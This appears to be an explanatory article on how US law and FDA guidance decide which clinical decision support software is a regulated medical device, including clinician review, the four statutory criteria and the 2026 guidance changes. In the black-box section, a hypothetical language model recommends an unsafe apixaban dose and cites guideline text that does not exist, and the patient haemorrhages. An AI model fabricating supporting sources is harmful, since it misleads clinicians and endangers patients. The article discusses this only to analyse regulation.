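# Independent clinician review as a regulatory boundary for autonomous medical AI

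## How US law decides which medical software the FDA reviews

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a category that ranges from tongue depressors to pacemakers and includes a good deal of software. A program that reads scans or recommends drugs can legally be a device. Since December 2016, federal law has excluded from this category software that gives recommendations to a clinician and is meant to let that clinician check the reasons for them. "Clinician" here means any licensed, registered or certified health worker, including nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as physicians. Software that makes a diagnosis on its own, such as IDx-DR, which screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, is not excluded and must pass FDA review before anyone can sell it.

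Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or advice about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. US law classifies only some of it as a device.

### Intended use

According to the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article whose maker means it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to prevent, treat, relieve or cure a disease. The definition also includes articles meant to affect the structure or function of the body.

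Whether software counts as a medical device depends almost entirely on its intended use, the legal term for what the maker means it to do. The FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online questionnaire for software developers, explains that the agency looks for the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. That intent can show in the company's claims, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. A company therefore cannot escape the definition by keeping quiet about what its product is for, though it still has a lot of control because it writes the claims and designs the screens. According to the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyses retinal images for signs of disease is a device, for example, but software that analyses them to let someone into a secure building is not.

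The FDA applies the test to each function of a program, not to the product as a whole. One hospital system can therefore contain a heart-rhythm detector that is a device, along with a scheduling tool and a drug-interaction checker that are not.

### Risk classes and routes to market

In the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, Congress told the FDA to sort devices into three classes by risk. Devices in all three classes are subject to general controls, unless a regulation exempts the device type. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists these controls, which include registering with the agency, listing products, following good manufacturing practice and reporting adverse events. Class I devices, which pose the lowest risk, are subject only to general controls. Class II devices may also be subject to special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as performance standards,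 labelling rules or particular test data. Class III devices are those that sustain life, are implanted, or present a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

A device's class largely determines its route to market, as the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* explains. Most class II devices, and a few in class I, go through a 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale, in its intended use, its technology and, where needed, its tested performance. The maker does not have to prove afresh that the device works. The Congressional Research Service noted in a 2016 review of Senate medical bills that a 510(k) usually requires no clinical data on safety and effectiveness. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which requires the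 maker to provide valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

A new kind of device has no predicate, so by law it automatically falls into class III, however low its risk. Its maker can seek a lower class through the De Novo route. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the maker argues that general controls, alone or with special controls, are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new class I or class II category and publishes any special controls for it. Later products of the same type can then use the first one as their predicate and enter by 510(k), so the first company carries most of the burden of proof. If the FDA declines, the device stays in class III and the company may not sell it.

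The FDA does not review every medical device before sale. Elastic bandages, for instance, are exempt. *The 21st Century Cures Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, cites a 2009 government audit that found 67% of device *types* exempt from premarket review, nearly all of them in class I. Makers of exempt devices must generally still follow the FDA's general controls.

### What Congress removed in 2016

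Before 2016, nobody outside the FDA could say with much confidence which decision support software the agency meant to regulate. It had promised guidance for years without publishing even a draft. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, complained to Health Data Management in *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* that the FDA said it regulated high-risk decision support and left low-risk software alone, but gave companies no way to tell the two apart.

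Industry took the problem to Congress. The SOFTWARE Act, a House bill from October 2013, aimed to remove the lowest-risk software from FDA oversight, according to Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act Seen as Status Quo for CDS Software*. Senators Michael Bennet and Orrin Hatch reintroduced a bill with a similar purpose in April 2015. The final version became section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which the President signed on 13 December 2016. Shortly before the Act passed, Medtech Insight's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs* reported that software lobbyists were "delighted" to see lawmakers getting around the agency.

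Section 3060 removes five kinds of software from the device definition: administrative software, wellness software, electronic patient records, software that stores or displays laboratory and device data, and certain decision support software (Shapiro and Newberger, 2017, *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation*). Shapiro and Newberger expected no controversy over the first three, which the FDA did not regulate in practice anyway. Decision support was different because it can directly affect which treatment a patient gets.

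The sponsors publicly defended the exclusion mostly on the grounds of low risk and certainty for developers. Bennet's examples in *Bennet, Hatch Reintroduce Bill to Cut Red Tape, Boost Innovation* (2015), a release from the senator's office, were calorie counters and activity trackers. These explain why Congress would exempt a wellness app, but they do little to explain why it would exempt a program that helps choose a cancer drug. Yet the FDA's own examples of software that can qualify include a program that ranks chemotherapy agents for a particular patient. Explaining that exemption requires Thompson's argument that if a physician can see the underlying information and double-check the recommendation, the software is only supporting the physician's practice. The American Hospital Association (AHA) later read the provision the same way, as separating software that supports a clinician's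 decision from software that replaces it. On this view, the risk is low even when the disease is grave, because a clinician decides whether to follow the program's recommendation.

Congress set four criteria, all of which a software function must meet to be "non-device CDS" (clinical decision support). The function must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor. It must display, analyse or print medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a clinician. It must also be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them.

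The exclusion does not cover software that meets the statutory criteria for class III. After public notice and comment, the government can also bring excluded decision support back under device law if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Shapiro and Newberger list the factors the government must weigh, including whether the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

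The same two lawyers saw a difficulty in the fourth criterion within weeks of its enactment. One benefit of decision support is that it shares the knowledge of the best-trained doctors with everyone else. The doctors who gain most from it are also likely to rely on it most, and are presumably the least able to spot a bad recommendation.

### Two thresholds

Regulating medical software involves two separate decisions, which people often confuse. One is whether a software function is a device. The other is how much evidence a device's maker must provide before selling it.

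Companies whose software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device avoid all of the FDA's device requirements. Laboratory information systems, which store and retrieve test data, used to be exempt class I devices. Their makers filed nothing for premarket review but still had to follow the FDA's manufacturing quality rules. Shapiro and Newberger observed that once the Cures Act took these systems out of the definition, no device requirements applied to them. Excluding decision support software also removes every device requirement, including the duty to report adverse events, so the FDA loses one of the main ways it would learn that a product was doing harm.

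Clinician review is a condition of that exclusion, but it is not enough. Software that analyses a medical image is a device even if a radiologist carefully checks the result, and so is software that gives recommendations to patients or their families instead of a clinician.

Once a product is a device, clinician review matters less explicitly, through risk and intended use. *Assistive* software produces output that a clinician is expected to interpret or confirm before it affects care. *Autonomous* software produces a result or action that takes effect without a clinician interpreting the case first. Suppose a company has 510(k) clearance for a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist, and now wants to sell a version that issues the finding itself. The model may be identical, but the intended use is new, and the FDA names a new intended use as one of the grounds on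 which a claim of substantial equivalence can fail. The company may then need a De Novo request or premarket approval, and it would have to show that the program is safe without a clinician checking its findings.

Enforcement discretion falls between the two thresholds: the FDA states that it will not enforce device requirements on a product that is legally still a device. Before 2016 the agency took this approach to software that only transfers and displays data from other devices, and Congress then excluded such software from the legal definition of a device. Enforcement discretion and statutory exclusion can feel the same to a developer from day to day, but the FDA can change its enforcement policy far more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

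The FDA explains most of this in guidance, which does not bind the agency or anyone else. When the FDA writes that a developer "should" do something, it is recommending it, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute. Guidance also changes. The FDA webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists drafts in 2017 and 2019, a final version in 2022 and a new one in January 2026, which the agency reissued the same month. The four criteria in the statute stayed the same throughout. Most developers will probably follow the guidance anyway, since it is the best evidence of what the agency will object to.

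### How often a program is wrong, and who notices

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged patient has the disease, which is what a clinician needs to know about that patient. Negative predictive value is the probability that a cleared patient does not have it.

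If a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, it flags 90 of the sick patients and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients and clears the other 810. Half of the 180 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is 50%. Of the 820 patients it clears, 810 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is about 99%. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, the same program catches 9 of them and raises 99 false alarms. Its positive predictive value drops to about 8%, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

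If the program is autonomous, those errors directly affect care. If it is assistive, a clinician is supposed to catch them, and whether that happens depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, such as treating one of the 99 false alarms as real because the screen flagged it, from errors of omission, such as overlooking the missed patient because no flag appeared. The more mistakes the clinician catches, the less the program's own accuracy matters to safety, and an assistive program whose mistakes all go uncaught is effectively autonomous.

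The fourth criterion does not settle which of these is closer to the truth, because it concerns what the software is *intended* to enable. A developer can satisfy it by giving clinicians what they need to review a recommendation, whether or not they do.

### The incentive

The clinician's role therefore affects a developer's costs. Thompson called the question of which software the FDA regulates "fundamental to both the cost and timelines" of product development. If a company's program works from ordinary medical records and presents its output to a doctor as options with reasons, the company may not need to submit anything to the FDA. If the same output takes effect without the doctor, the program is a device, quite possibly of a new type.

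This lighter treatment of reviewable software probably encourages developers to keep a clinician in place, but a clinician's presence in the workflow is weak evidence of that effect. Hospitals may want a doctor to sign off, a company may fear lawsuits, or the software may not be good enough to work alone. Imaging software is a useful comparison because clinician review cannot exclude it from the device definition. If developers of imaging software also keep a doctor in the workflow, the exclusion cannot fully explain the practice.

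## What the FDA requires before clinician review counts

Clinician review matters only under the last of the four statutory criteria. A program that fails any of the first three is a device, no matter how carefully clinicians check it. In its guidance of 29 January 2026, the FDA explains how it applies each criterion, mostly through dozens of short examples of software that is or is not a device.

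### Criterion 1: images, signals and patterns

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the exclusion does not cover software "intended to acquire, process, or analyze" medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from a "signal acquisition system". Such a system includes equipment that measures something about the body for a medical purpose, such as the electrodes used to record the heart's electrical activity in an electrocardiogram (ECG).

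The FDA reads these words broadly. A medical image can be a CT scan, a tissue slide or a photograph of a mole. Even an ordinary snapshot counts if software analyses it for a medical purpose. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements, such as an ECG trace or the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. The FDA also includes genetic sequences.

Software can meet Criterion 1 if a clinician or another device has already turned the raw data into a finding. For example, an exempt program may use a radiologist's written report of a suspicious lesion, which is medical information, but a program that finds the lesion in the mammogram is a device. An exempt program may also use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, but not the stream of readings from a glucose monitor.

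Measurements repeated at longer intervals are harder to classify, and the FDA acknowledges a continuum. In its examples, the agency counts hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, as well as a series of blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours. It does not count a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry or the average number of steps a patient with lung disease walks per day. The 2026 guidance adds that routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern by themselves. A developer whose program uses readings taken every eight hours still has to guess whether they form a pattern.

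Clinician review alone never exempts a product from being a device. In one of the FDA's examples, a program analyzes an abnormality in a medical image and gives the clinician a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The FDA says the program fails only Criteria 1 and 2, and tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it does not mention. On that assumption, the program offers options and lets the clinician check the basis for them, but it is still a device. Software that drafts a radiotherapy plan from a patient's scans is also a device, although the FDA describes the plan as one for a clinician to review.

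The FDA's reason for this criterion is that it has long regulated products like mammogram-analysis software as devices. The criterion is hard to justify by how easily a clinician can check the result. A radiologist can look at the same mammogram as the software, which may be easier than an oncologist's task of checking a ranking of drugs against a database of trials.

Under the U.S. Code, the government may consider how an exempt function affects a regulated function in the same product when it assesses the regulated function's safety.

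### Criteria 2 and 3: medical information, for a clinician

Criterion 2 limits the information the software can use. The FDA accepts the kind of patient information that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries, as well as guidelines, published studies and drug labelling. Information that rarely comes up in such conversations can also qualify if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to care. A calculator that estimates heart risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a standard blood test meets this criterion. At the FDA's town hall in March 2026, Faruq and Deoras explained that the calculator fails both Criterion 1 and Criterion 2 if the developer adds genetic variants with no established relevance. Criterion 2 makes review more feasible, because a clinician can hardly assess advice based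 on a measurement that nobody in medicine knows how to interpret.

Criterion 3 requires the recommendations to be for a clinician, a term the FDA defines broadly enough to include respiratory therapists and clinical social workers. Any kind of clinician meets this requirement, but their training matters under Criterion 4, because the developer has to name the intended user and provide information that user can understand. An oncologist may be able to assess a ranking of chemotherapy drugs from the trial reports, but a licensed practical nurse probably could not. The same ranking and documents might therefore fail Criterion 4 if the company sold the software for use by those nurses.

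Because the exclusion covers only advice to clinicians, software that advises patients fails Criterion 3, no matter how well its recommendations are explained. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. Medical supervision does not change the result. Asked at the town hall about software inside an ultrasound device that patients operate under medical oversight, Deoras said it would fail Criterion 3 if it gave recommendations to the patient.

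This fits the defence of the exclusion that Thompson gave Health Data Management, since patients usually lack the clinical training to double-check the advice. Failing Criterion 3 does not always lead to FDA review, though, because the FDA applies its older policies to patient software and exercises enforcement discretion under some of them.

Criterion 3 also rules out software that replaces or directs the clinician's judgement. The FDA generally wants software to offer options instead of a single answer, though it relaxed this position in January 2026.

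### Criterion 4: what the developer has to disclose

Under Criterion 4, the clinician must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, but Congress did not define "basis". The FDA has instead issued non-binding recommendations about what to disclose.

The developer should first state what the software is for, which clinicians should use it and for which patients. The FDA considers this information when it judges whether a decision is time-critical, meaning that the clinician would probably have too little time to examine the basis of the advice. Software for such decisions fails Criterion 4 whatever else the developer discloses.

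The developer should also describe in plain language what medical information the program needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. A doctor who knows that a program uses kidney function, for example, can notice that the latest result in the record is two years old.

The developer should also explain in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm. The explanation should summarise the approach, such as meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), an expert panel or machine learning, and describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether those patients resemble their own. It should also give the results of validation studies and identify any groups of patients in whom the developer has not tested the algorithm or in whom its performance varies widely.

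Finally, the output should show the relevant facts about the patient, along with any gaps or problems in the data, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the program applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

Only these patient-specific facts have to appear in the software's output. The rest can go in the software or its labelling, so a developer could describe the training data in a manual that a busy doctor may never open. The FDA recommends avoiding information overload by presenting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes this emphasis on usability as much stronger than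 in 2022, while the list of disclosures has carried over.

The FDA expects adequate background information in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary.

### Two lists of options, one of them exempt

Two of the FDA's examples show the importance of disclosure. One program lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. The other lists follow-up options after an annual mammogram, using the medical record and the radiologist's report, not the image. Neither decision is time-critical, and the FDA expects the clinician to have enough time and training to study the basis of the advice.

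| | Kidney-disease treatment list | Mammography follow-up list |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, user and patients | The developer states all three | The developer states all three |
| Inputs | The clinician can see what the program uses, and there are requirements for data quality | The clinician cannot tell which items the program takes from the record or the radiologist's report |
| Algorithm, data and validation | A plain-language description names the practice guidelines, which explain their own evidence | The developer reports 100,000 training cases from 10 sites and summary performance, but too little about the training and validation data |
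| Individual patient | The output shows how the patient matches the guideline criteria and whether any expected input is missing | The output gives the options without the key variables behind them |
| Result | Meets Criterion 4 | Fails Criterion 4, so it is a device |

Three additions would resolve the FDA's objections to the mammography program. Its developer would have to tell clinicians which information the program takes from the record and the report, whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases, and how the cases were spread across clinical sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. For each patient, the program would also have to show which variables most influenced its list.

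The developer could make all these changes without changing the model or improving its accuracy. The FDA wants clinicians to see validation results but sets no minimum for them. A mediocre program that reports its performance honestly could therefore meet Criterion 4, while a more accurate one with undisclosed inputs would fail. That makes sense if clinicians read the disclosures and discount weak advice, but if they do not, the worse program avoids regulation that the better one faces.

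In another pair of examples, two programs search databases of clinical studies, one to rank chemotherapy drugs and the other to rank treatments for depression. The cancer program meets Criterion 4 because it gives the oncologist the full study reports, a brief summary of each study's strength, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings from the drugs' labelling. The depression program fails because it does not provide the full reports, identify the closest studies, or show the warnings.

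### Whether a black-box model can qualify

The kidney program is an easy case because the guideline it relies on exists outside the software, so a nephrologist can open it and check whether it supports the suggested treatment. A black-box model is a less clear case. Nobody can trace its output step by step to reasons, usually because the output comes from a very large number of learned numerical weights.

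The FDA does not exclude such models outright. Its guidance mentions machine learning among the approaches a developer might summarise for clinicians. When asked about large language models, Deoras said that software using one "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables independent review, but did not describe a product that would pass.

Lawyers who advise developers have been cautious. Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance* warns that it will be harder for black-box models to qualify unless developers add features that explain the output. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* tells makers of language-model tools to consider whether their training data are accessible enough for a clinician to complete the review. The FDA asks only for a description of the data, not for access to them. Even that may be difficult to provide for a company that builds its product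 on another firm's model and knows little about how that firm trained it.

Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that language models fail Criterion 4 if one takes its wording seriously. On this view, the real basis of a model's recommendation is a series of probabilities for the next piece of text, which no clinician can usefully inspect. An explanation the model writes afterwards is more output, and may not describe how it reached the answer. The model may also invent a citation, or cite a real source that does not support the claim. It often presents one confident recommendation without showing how uncertain it is.

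The first objection depends on whether "basis" means the computation inside the model or the facts and evidence that support the recommendation. The second reading fits the FDA's examples better, and a clinician can often check those facts and evidence without knowing how the model works. Under the first reading, almost no modern machine learning could qualify, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA's willingness to let developers summarize their machine-learning methods.

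A hypothetical case from Xu shows what this reading can and cannot achieve. An 82-year-old weighing 58 kg, with a blood creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL (a sign of poor kidney function), needs the blood thinner apixaban. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, but the prescribing information recommends 2.5 mg for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. A language model recommends 5 mg anyway and cites guideline text that does not exist. The physician, short of time, approves the dose, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

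A physician who opened the prescribing information would have caught the mistake without knowing anything about the model. But the explanation on the screen was false, so reading it carefully would only have made the dose look safer. A better tool could link to the prescribing information and show the patient's age, weight and creatinine beside the three thresholds. That tool would have a good claim to meet Criterion 4 even with a black-box model. The FDA similarly recommends that drug-interaction alerts link directly to a trusted and current source.

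The claim is weaker when the model's output is based only on a pattern it learned from data. Suppose a model predicts which patients will respond to a drug from 300 items in the medical record, and no guideline contains a comparable rule. The developer can disclose the training data, the validation results and the most influential variables. That helps a doctor judge whether the model tends to work for similar patients, but does little to show whether the prediction is right for the patient at hand. A doctor who follows it is arguably relying primarily on the model.

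The FDA accepts some recommendations that rest on statistical comparison. Its example is a program for chronic lung disease that uses a patient's age and average daily steps to list follow-up options. The clinician sees how the patient compares with similar people in the underlying database and learns about problems such as days with missing data. A clinician can easily weigh two inputs against their own impression of a patient, but not three hundred. The guidance does not specify how many inputs a clinician can realistically review.

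### Intended review and actual review

If doctors at a hospital accepted every suggestion from the kidney-disease program within two seconds, the program would still meet Criterion 4, because the wording of the U.S. Code does not require the developer to show that clinicians review anything.

The FDA can infer intent from a product's claims, so a company that advertised its program as a way to avoid reading guidelines would give the agency evidence that it wanted doctors to rely on the program. The FDA also considers how automated the software is when it applies Criterion 4, citing automation bias. But if a developer provides good explanations and doctors habitually ignore them, their behavior is weak evidence of what the developer intended.

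Xu would look at practice instead, at least when deciding who is liable for harm. In another of Xu's invented cases, a chatbot assesses suicide risk, staff review only the cases above a set risk threshold, and clinicians have accepted 99% of its "low-risk" ratings over the past year. Xu would reconsider whether this system really has human review. But a high acceptance rate is ambiguous evidence, because clinicians should usually accept the output of an accurate program. The rate at which they accept wrong ratings would be more informative, and measuring it requires experiments or careful audits.

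The FDA comes closest to asking for such evidence when it discusses usability testing, in which a developer watches intended users work with the product. It says developers may need this testing "in some cases" to evaluate whether they have met Criterion 4. Deoras said at the town hall that the FDA has no specific recommendations about what kind of test would be enough, though it may ask for information on testing if it doubts a product's status. A usability test can show that doctors can find and understand an explanation, but it is weaker evidence that they will still read it months later on a busy ward.

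In most cases, the developer is the first to judge whether its product is a device. According to Deoras, a company that is unsure can email the FDA, submit a 513(g) request for a formal determination, or use a Q-Submission to discuss the criteria with FDA staff. A developer that wrongly concludes its product is not a device is selling one without meeting the requirements, but the FDA can object only after it learns of the product.

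*A digital twin approach for transforming prescription drug labeling* gives an example of this self-assessment. The paper proposes a companion to drug labels that would simulate a drug's effects in virtual groups of patients. It assesses the tool against the four criteria and concludes that it can be non-device CDS if its developers scope and build it to meet them. For Criterion 1, for instance, the simulations would use study data rather than raw physiological signals. This is only one proposal, but it shows that the exclusion can influence a tool's design before there is a product for the FDA to see.

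### Bringing software back under regulation

*The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, a 2018 law review article, describes Congress as "expressly stripping FDA of jurisdiction" over the excluded software. The FDA therefore cannot resume regulating an exempt product just because the product has come to worry it. But section 520(o)(3) gives the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the FDA, a way to restore that authority.

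Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary must publish the finding of likely serious harm in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with the reasoning and evidence behind it and a proposed order. The public gets at least 30 days to comment. The function loses its exclusion only if the Secretary then issues a final order that identifies it. This power covers decision support, patient records and software that displays laboratory or device data, but not administrative or wellness software.

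In making the finding, the Secretary must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed to perform as intended, and how far it is intended to support a clinician's judgement. The Secretary must also consider the intended user and setting, and whether a clinician has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the advice.

That last consideration reflects actual working conditions more closely than Criterion 4 does. A program's recommendations might be well explained and concern decisions that can safely wait until the next day, but its users might be doctors who have a minute for each patient. The program could plausibly meet Criterion 4, and the Secretary could still conclude that its users have no reasonable opportunity for review. Doctors who have plenty of time and don't use it would not count against the program under this heading, because the legal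 test is whether they have the opportunity.

The Secretary also needs evidence of likely harm, and the exclusion makes this evidence harder to collect because it frees developers from the duty to report adverse events. Congress partly made up for this by requiring a public report every two years on the risks and benefits of all five kinds of excluded software. The fourth report, the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), covers July 2022 to July 2024 and draws on expert interviews, published research, adverse event reports and public comments. It found more benefits than risks. That is mildly reassuring about excluded software in general, but such a review can easily miss a single program whose bad advice doctors accept without noticing the mistake, since nobody would report it.

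## The rule against single recommendations and its 2026 reversal

From September 2022 to January 2026, the FDA's position, based on Criterion 3, was that software giving a clinician one specific recommendation was a device, while software offering a list of options could stay exempt. Developers could often comply by changing the display without changing the model, so the rule offers an unusually direct test of whether the legal boundary shapes products. If developers design around the boundary, some should have replaced single answers with lists.

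### From risk to the form of the advice

Long before the Cures Act, the FDA tried to exempt software that was subject to human review. Its first software policy, a 1987 draft, exempted products intended to "involve competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs", according to *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2022), the law firm Sidley's critique of the 2022 guidance. Companies complained that clinicians would struggle to fully understand increasingly complex software, and the FDA eventually abandoned the policy.

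After the Cures Act, the FDA published draft guidance in December 2017 and revised it in September 2019. The 2019 draft graded software by risk, using a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the grade depended on how important the software's information was to the decision and on the state of the patient's health. The FDA planned not to enforce device requirements on software that informed care for non-serious conditions, such as a program that suggests possible allergens.

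At a webinar in October 2022, the FDA said it had received 67 sets of comments on that draft. Some asked for broader enforcement discretion and others for narrower. The hospital federation FAH (2020) objected that the draft strayed from the language of the statute.

The final guidance of 28 September 2022 dropped the risk framework and the planned discretion, and the FDA instead looked at the form of the advice. According to Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), which despite its title is a transcript of the September 2022 text, software failed Criterion 3 if it provided a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". The FDA's reason was that such software directed clinicians instead of supporting them. Software that provided a list, even a ranked one, could meet the criterion.

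In the FDA's examples, a program that ranked approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer could be exempt, but one that used the diagnosis and biopsy result to identify one such drug was a device, only because it gave a single answer. The FDA also counted risk scores as specific outputs, so a program that identified patients with possible opioid addiction was a device too.

When asked at the webinar how many options a list needed, Jessica Paulsen, an FDA division director, said that the agency had set no number and that it "might be a couple, a few". Paulsen thought that advice to do nothing, shown on its own, sounded like a directive. The rule on risk scores was less strict in practice, Paulsen explained, because under an older policy the FDA did not enforce device requirements on simple calculators that clinicians use routinely.

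### The reason for preferring lists

The FDA was worried about automation bias, arguing that a clinician who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. This is plausible, because a doctor who sees three drugs has to choose one, and choosing usually takes at least brief thought about why. The rule was also practical. Since FDA staff cannot see whether doctors think about the alternatives, they could check a screenshot to see whether the program offers any.

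The FDA cited thin evidence. Its only reference for the claim about single answers was a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings on decision support in time-critical systems, from an aeronautics institute's conference. An oncologist choosing a drug usually has much longer to think than the users of such systems.

Developers could also satisfy the rule without achieving its purpose, because a hurried doctor can take the first item on a ranked list as readily as a single answer. Sidley's lawyers added that a list could do harm if one diagnosis was by far the most probable and the developer had to add unlikely ones to the list. The FDA has since moved away from a sharp division. It suggested in an August 2026 discussion paper that "non-directive" and "action-directing" information may lie on a continuum, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled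 Medical Devices* (2026).

### The petitions

On 6 February 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, health care providers and insurers, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance. The coalition's general counsel was Thompson, who had complained before the Cures Act that companies could not tell which software the agency regulated. Fox reported in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* that the coalition wanted the FDA to confirm that exempt software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment pathway.

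The coalition's main legal argument was that Congress had exempted software that provides "recommendations" and had said nothing about how specific they could be. It also accused the FDA of an "end run" around the procedure Congress had created for bringing harmful software back under regulation. This is a serious objection, since the guidance treated a whole class of products as devices without the finding of likely harm that the procedure requires. The FDA would presumably answer that software that directs a clinician never met the criteria for exemption, so the procedure did not apply.

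The coalition's claim that the FDA's record showed no public health problem is weaker. According to Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026), the FDA acknowledged in its 2024 report that adverse events may be underrepresented, because developers of exempt software do not have to report them.

Barbara Evans, a law and engineering professor at the University of Florida, filed a separate petition on free speech grounds. According to FDAnews' *Petitioner Says FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance Violates First Amendment*, she argued that the guidance kept physicians from fully disclosing critical health information.

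MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to detect heart conditions, found the added clarity helpful.

### Whether products changed

The clearest evidence that the rule affected design would be a named product that switched from showing one answer to showing a list after September 2022, with the developer's explanation for the change. Most of the critics' evidence is more general.

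Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, makes the most specific claim about developers' past conduct. Gottlieb (2025) wrote in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that many developers of electronic record systems "intentionally limited their software's features" to avoid costly and uncertain regulation. He added that developers often built the analytical functions as stand-alone devices, which hospitals could buy separately and connect to their record systems.

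Gottlieb was well placed to know this, but named no company or feature, and attributed the restraint to the criteria in the 2016 Act rather than to the single-answer rule. Gottlieb's only claim about the 2022 guidance was a prediction that developers might leave features out. Gottlieb mainly feared that the FDA would regulate record software merely because it combined many kinds of data so well that clinicians would tend to accept its conclusions. Gottlieb, who was FDA commissioner when the agency issued its 2017 draft, called for a return to its policies of 2017 to 2019.

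*FDA loosens AI oversight* (Lazarus, 2026) addresses the single-answer rule more directly. Lazarus, a physician, wrote that developers and clinicians had complained for years about "artificial constraints" on design, which made tools less helpful and more confusing. This describes an effect on real products, but Lazarus is reporting it second-hand. The coalition's warning that the FDA was dissuading innovators came from companies with an interest in lighter regulation.

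The FDA's webinar contains better evidence that developers at least considered the rule when designing products. Haroon Hameed described an application that suggests treatments for back pain, and asked whether a choice between physical therapy, medication and a procedure would count as multiple options. Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the FDA's digital health centre, said this sounded "on the right track". Mark Sendak of Duke asked how to train an algorithm so that its predictions came early enough not to be time-critical. O'Leary also said that some developers might use the guidance to "adjust their product and choose that non-device path", while others would seek FDA authorization. These exchanges show people fitting products to the criteria with the agency's encouragement, but they don't show what those people eventually sold.

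Some products probably stayed as they were. Thompson told Al-Faruque (2023), in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, that the petition gave legal cover to companies that followed their own reading of the statute. Such a company could have kept its single recommendation and waited for the FDA to object. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health records, told the FDA in December 2022 that hospitals often create and configure alerts themselves. In those hospitals, a rule aimed at developers might have done little to change what doctors saw.

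Some developers considered the rule when they designed products, and it probably led some of them to show lists or leave features out. The evidence does not show how many did so, or whether patients were better or worse off.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

In early 2025, experts said the new Trump administration could roll back the guidance, according to Healthcare Dive. On 6 January 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced a revised version.

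Under the FDA's 2026 change, software that provides a specific output or directive still fails Criterion 3 and is therefore still a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. This is narrower than the permission to give one answer that many summaries describe.

The FDA pairs each example of this policy with variants that it would still regulate. For example, it would not enforce device requirements on a program that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. It would enforce them if the program also diagnosed a bacterial infection by analysing spectroscopy data, which measures how a sample interacts with light. The program would then be processing a signal, which Criterion 1 rules out.

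Another program assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, using their history, how long they have had symptoms and clinical findings in their records. The FDA would not regulate this program either. It would regulate a version for acute back pain caused by trauma or another emergency, where the patient may need immediate treatment and the clinician may have no time to check the advice.

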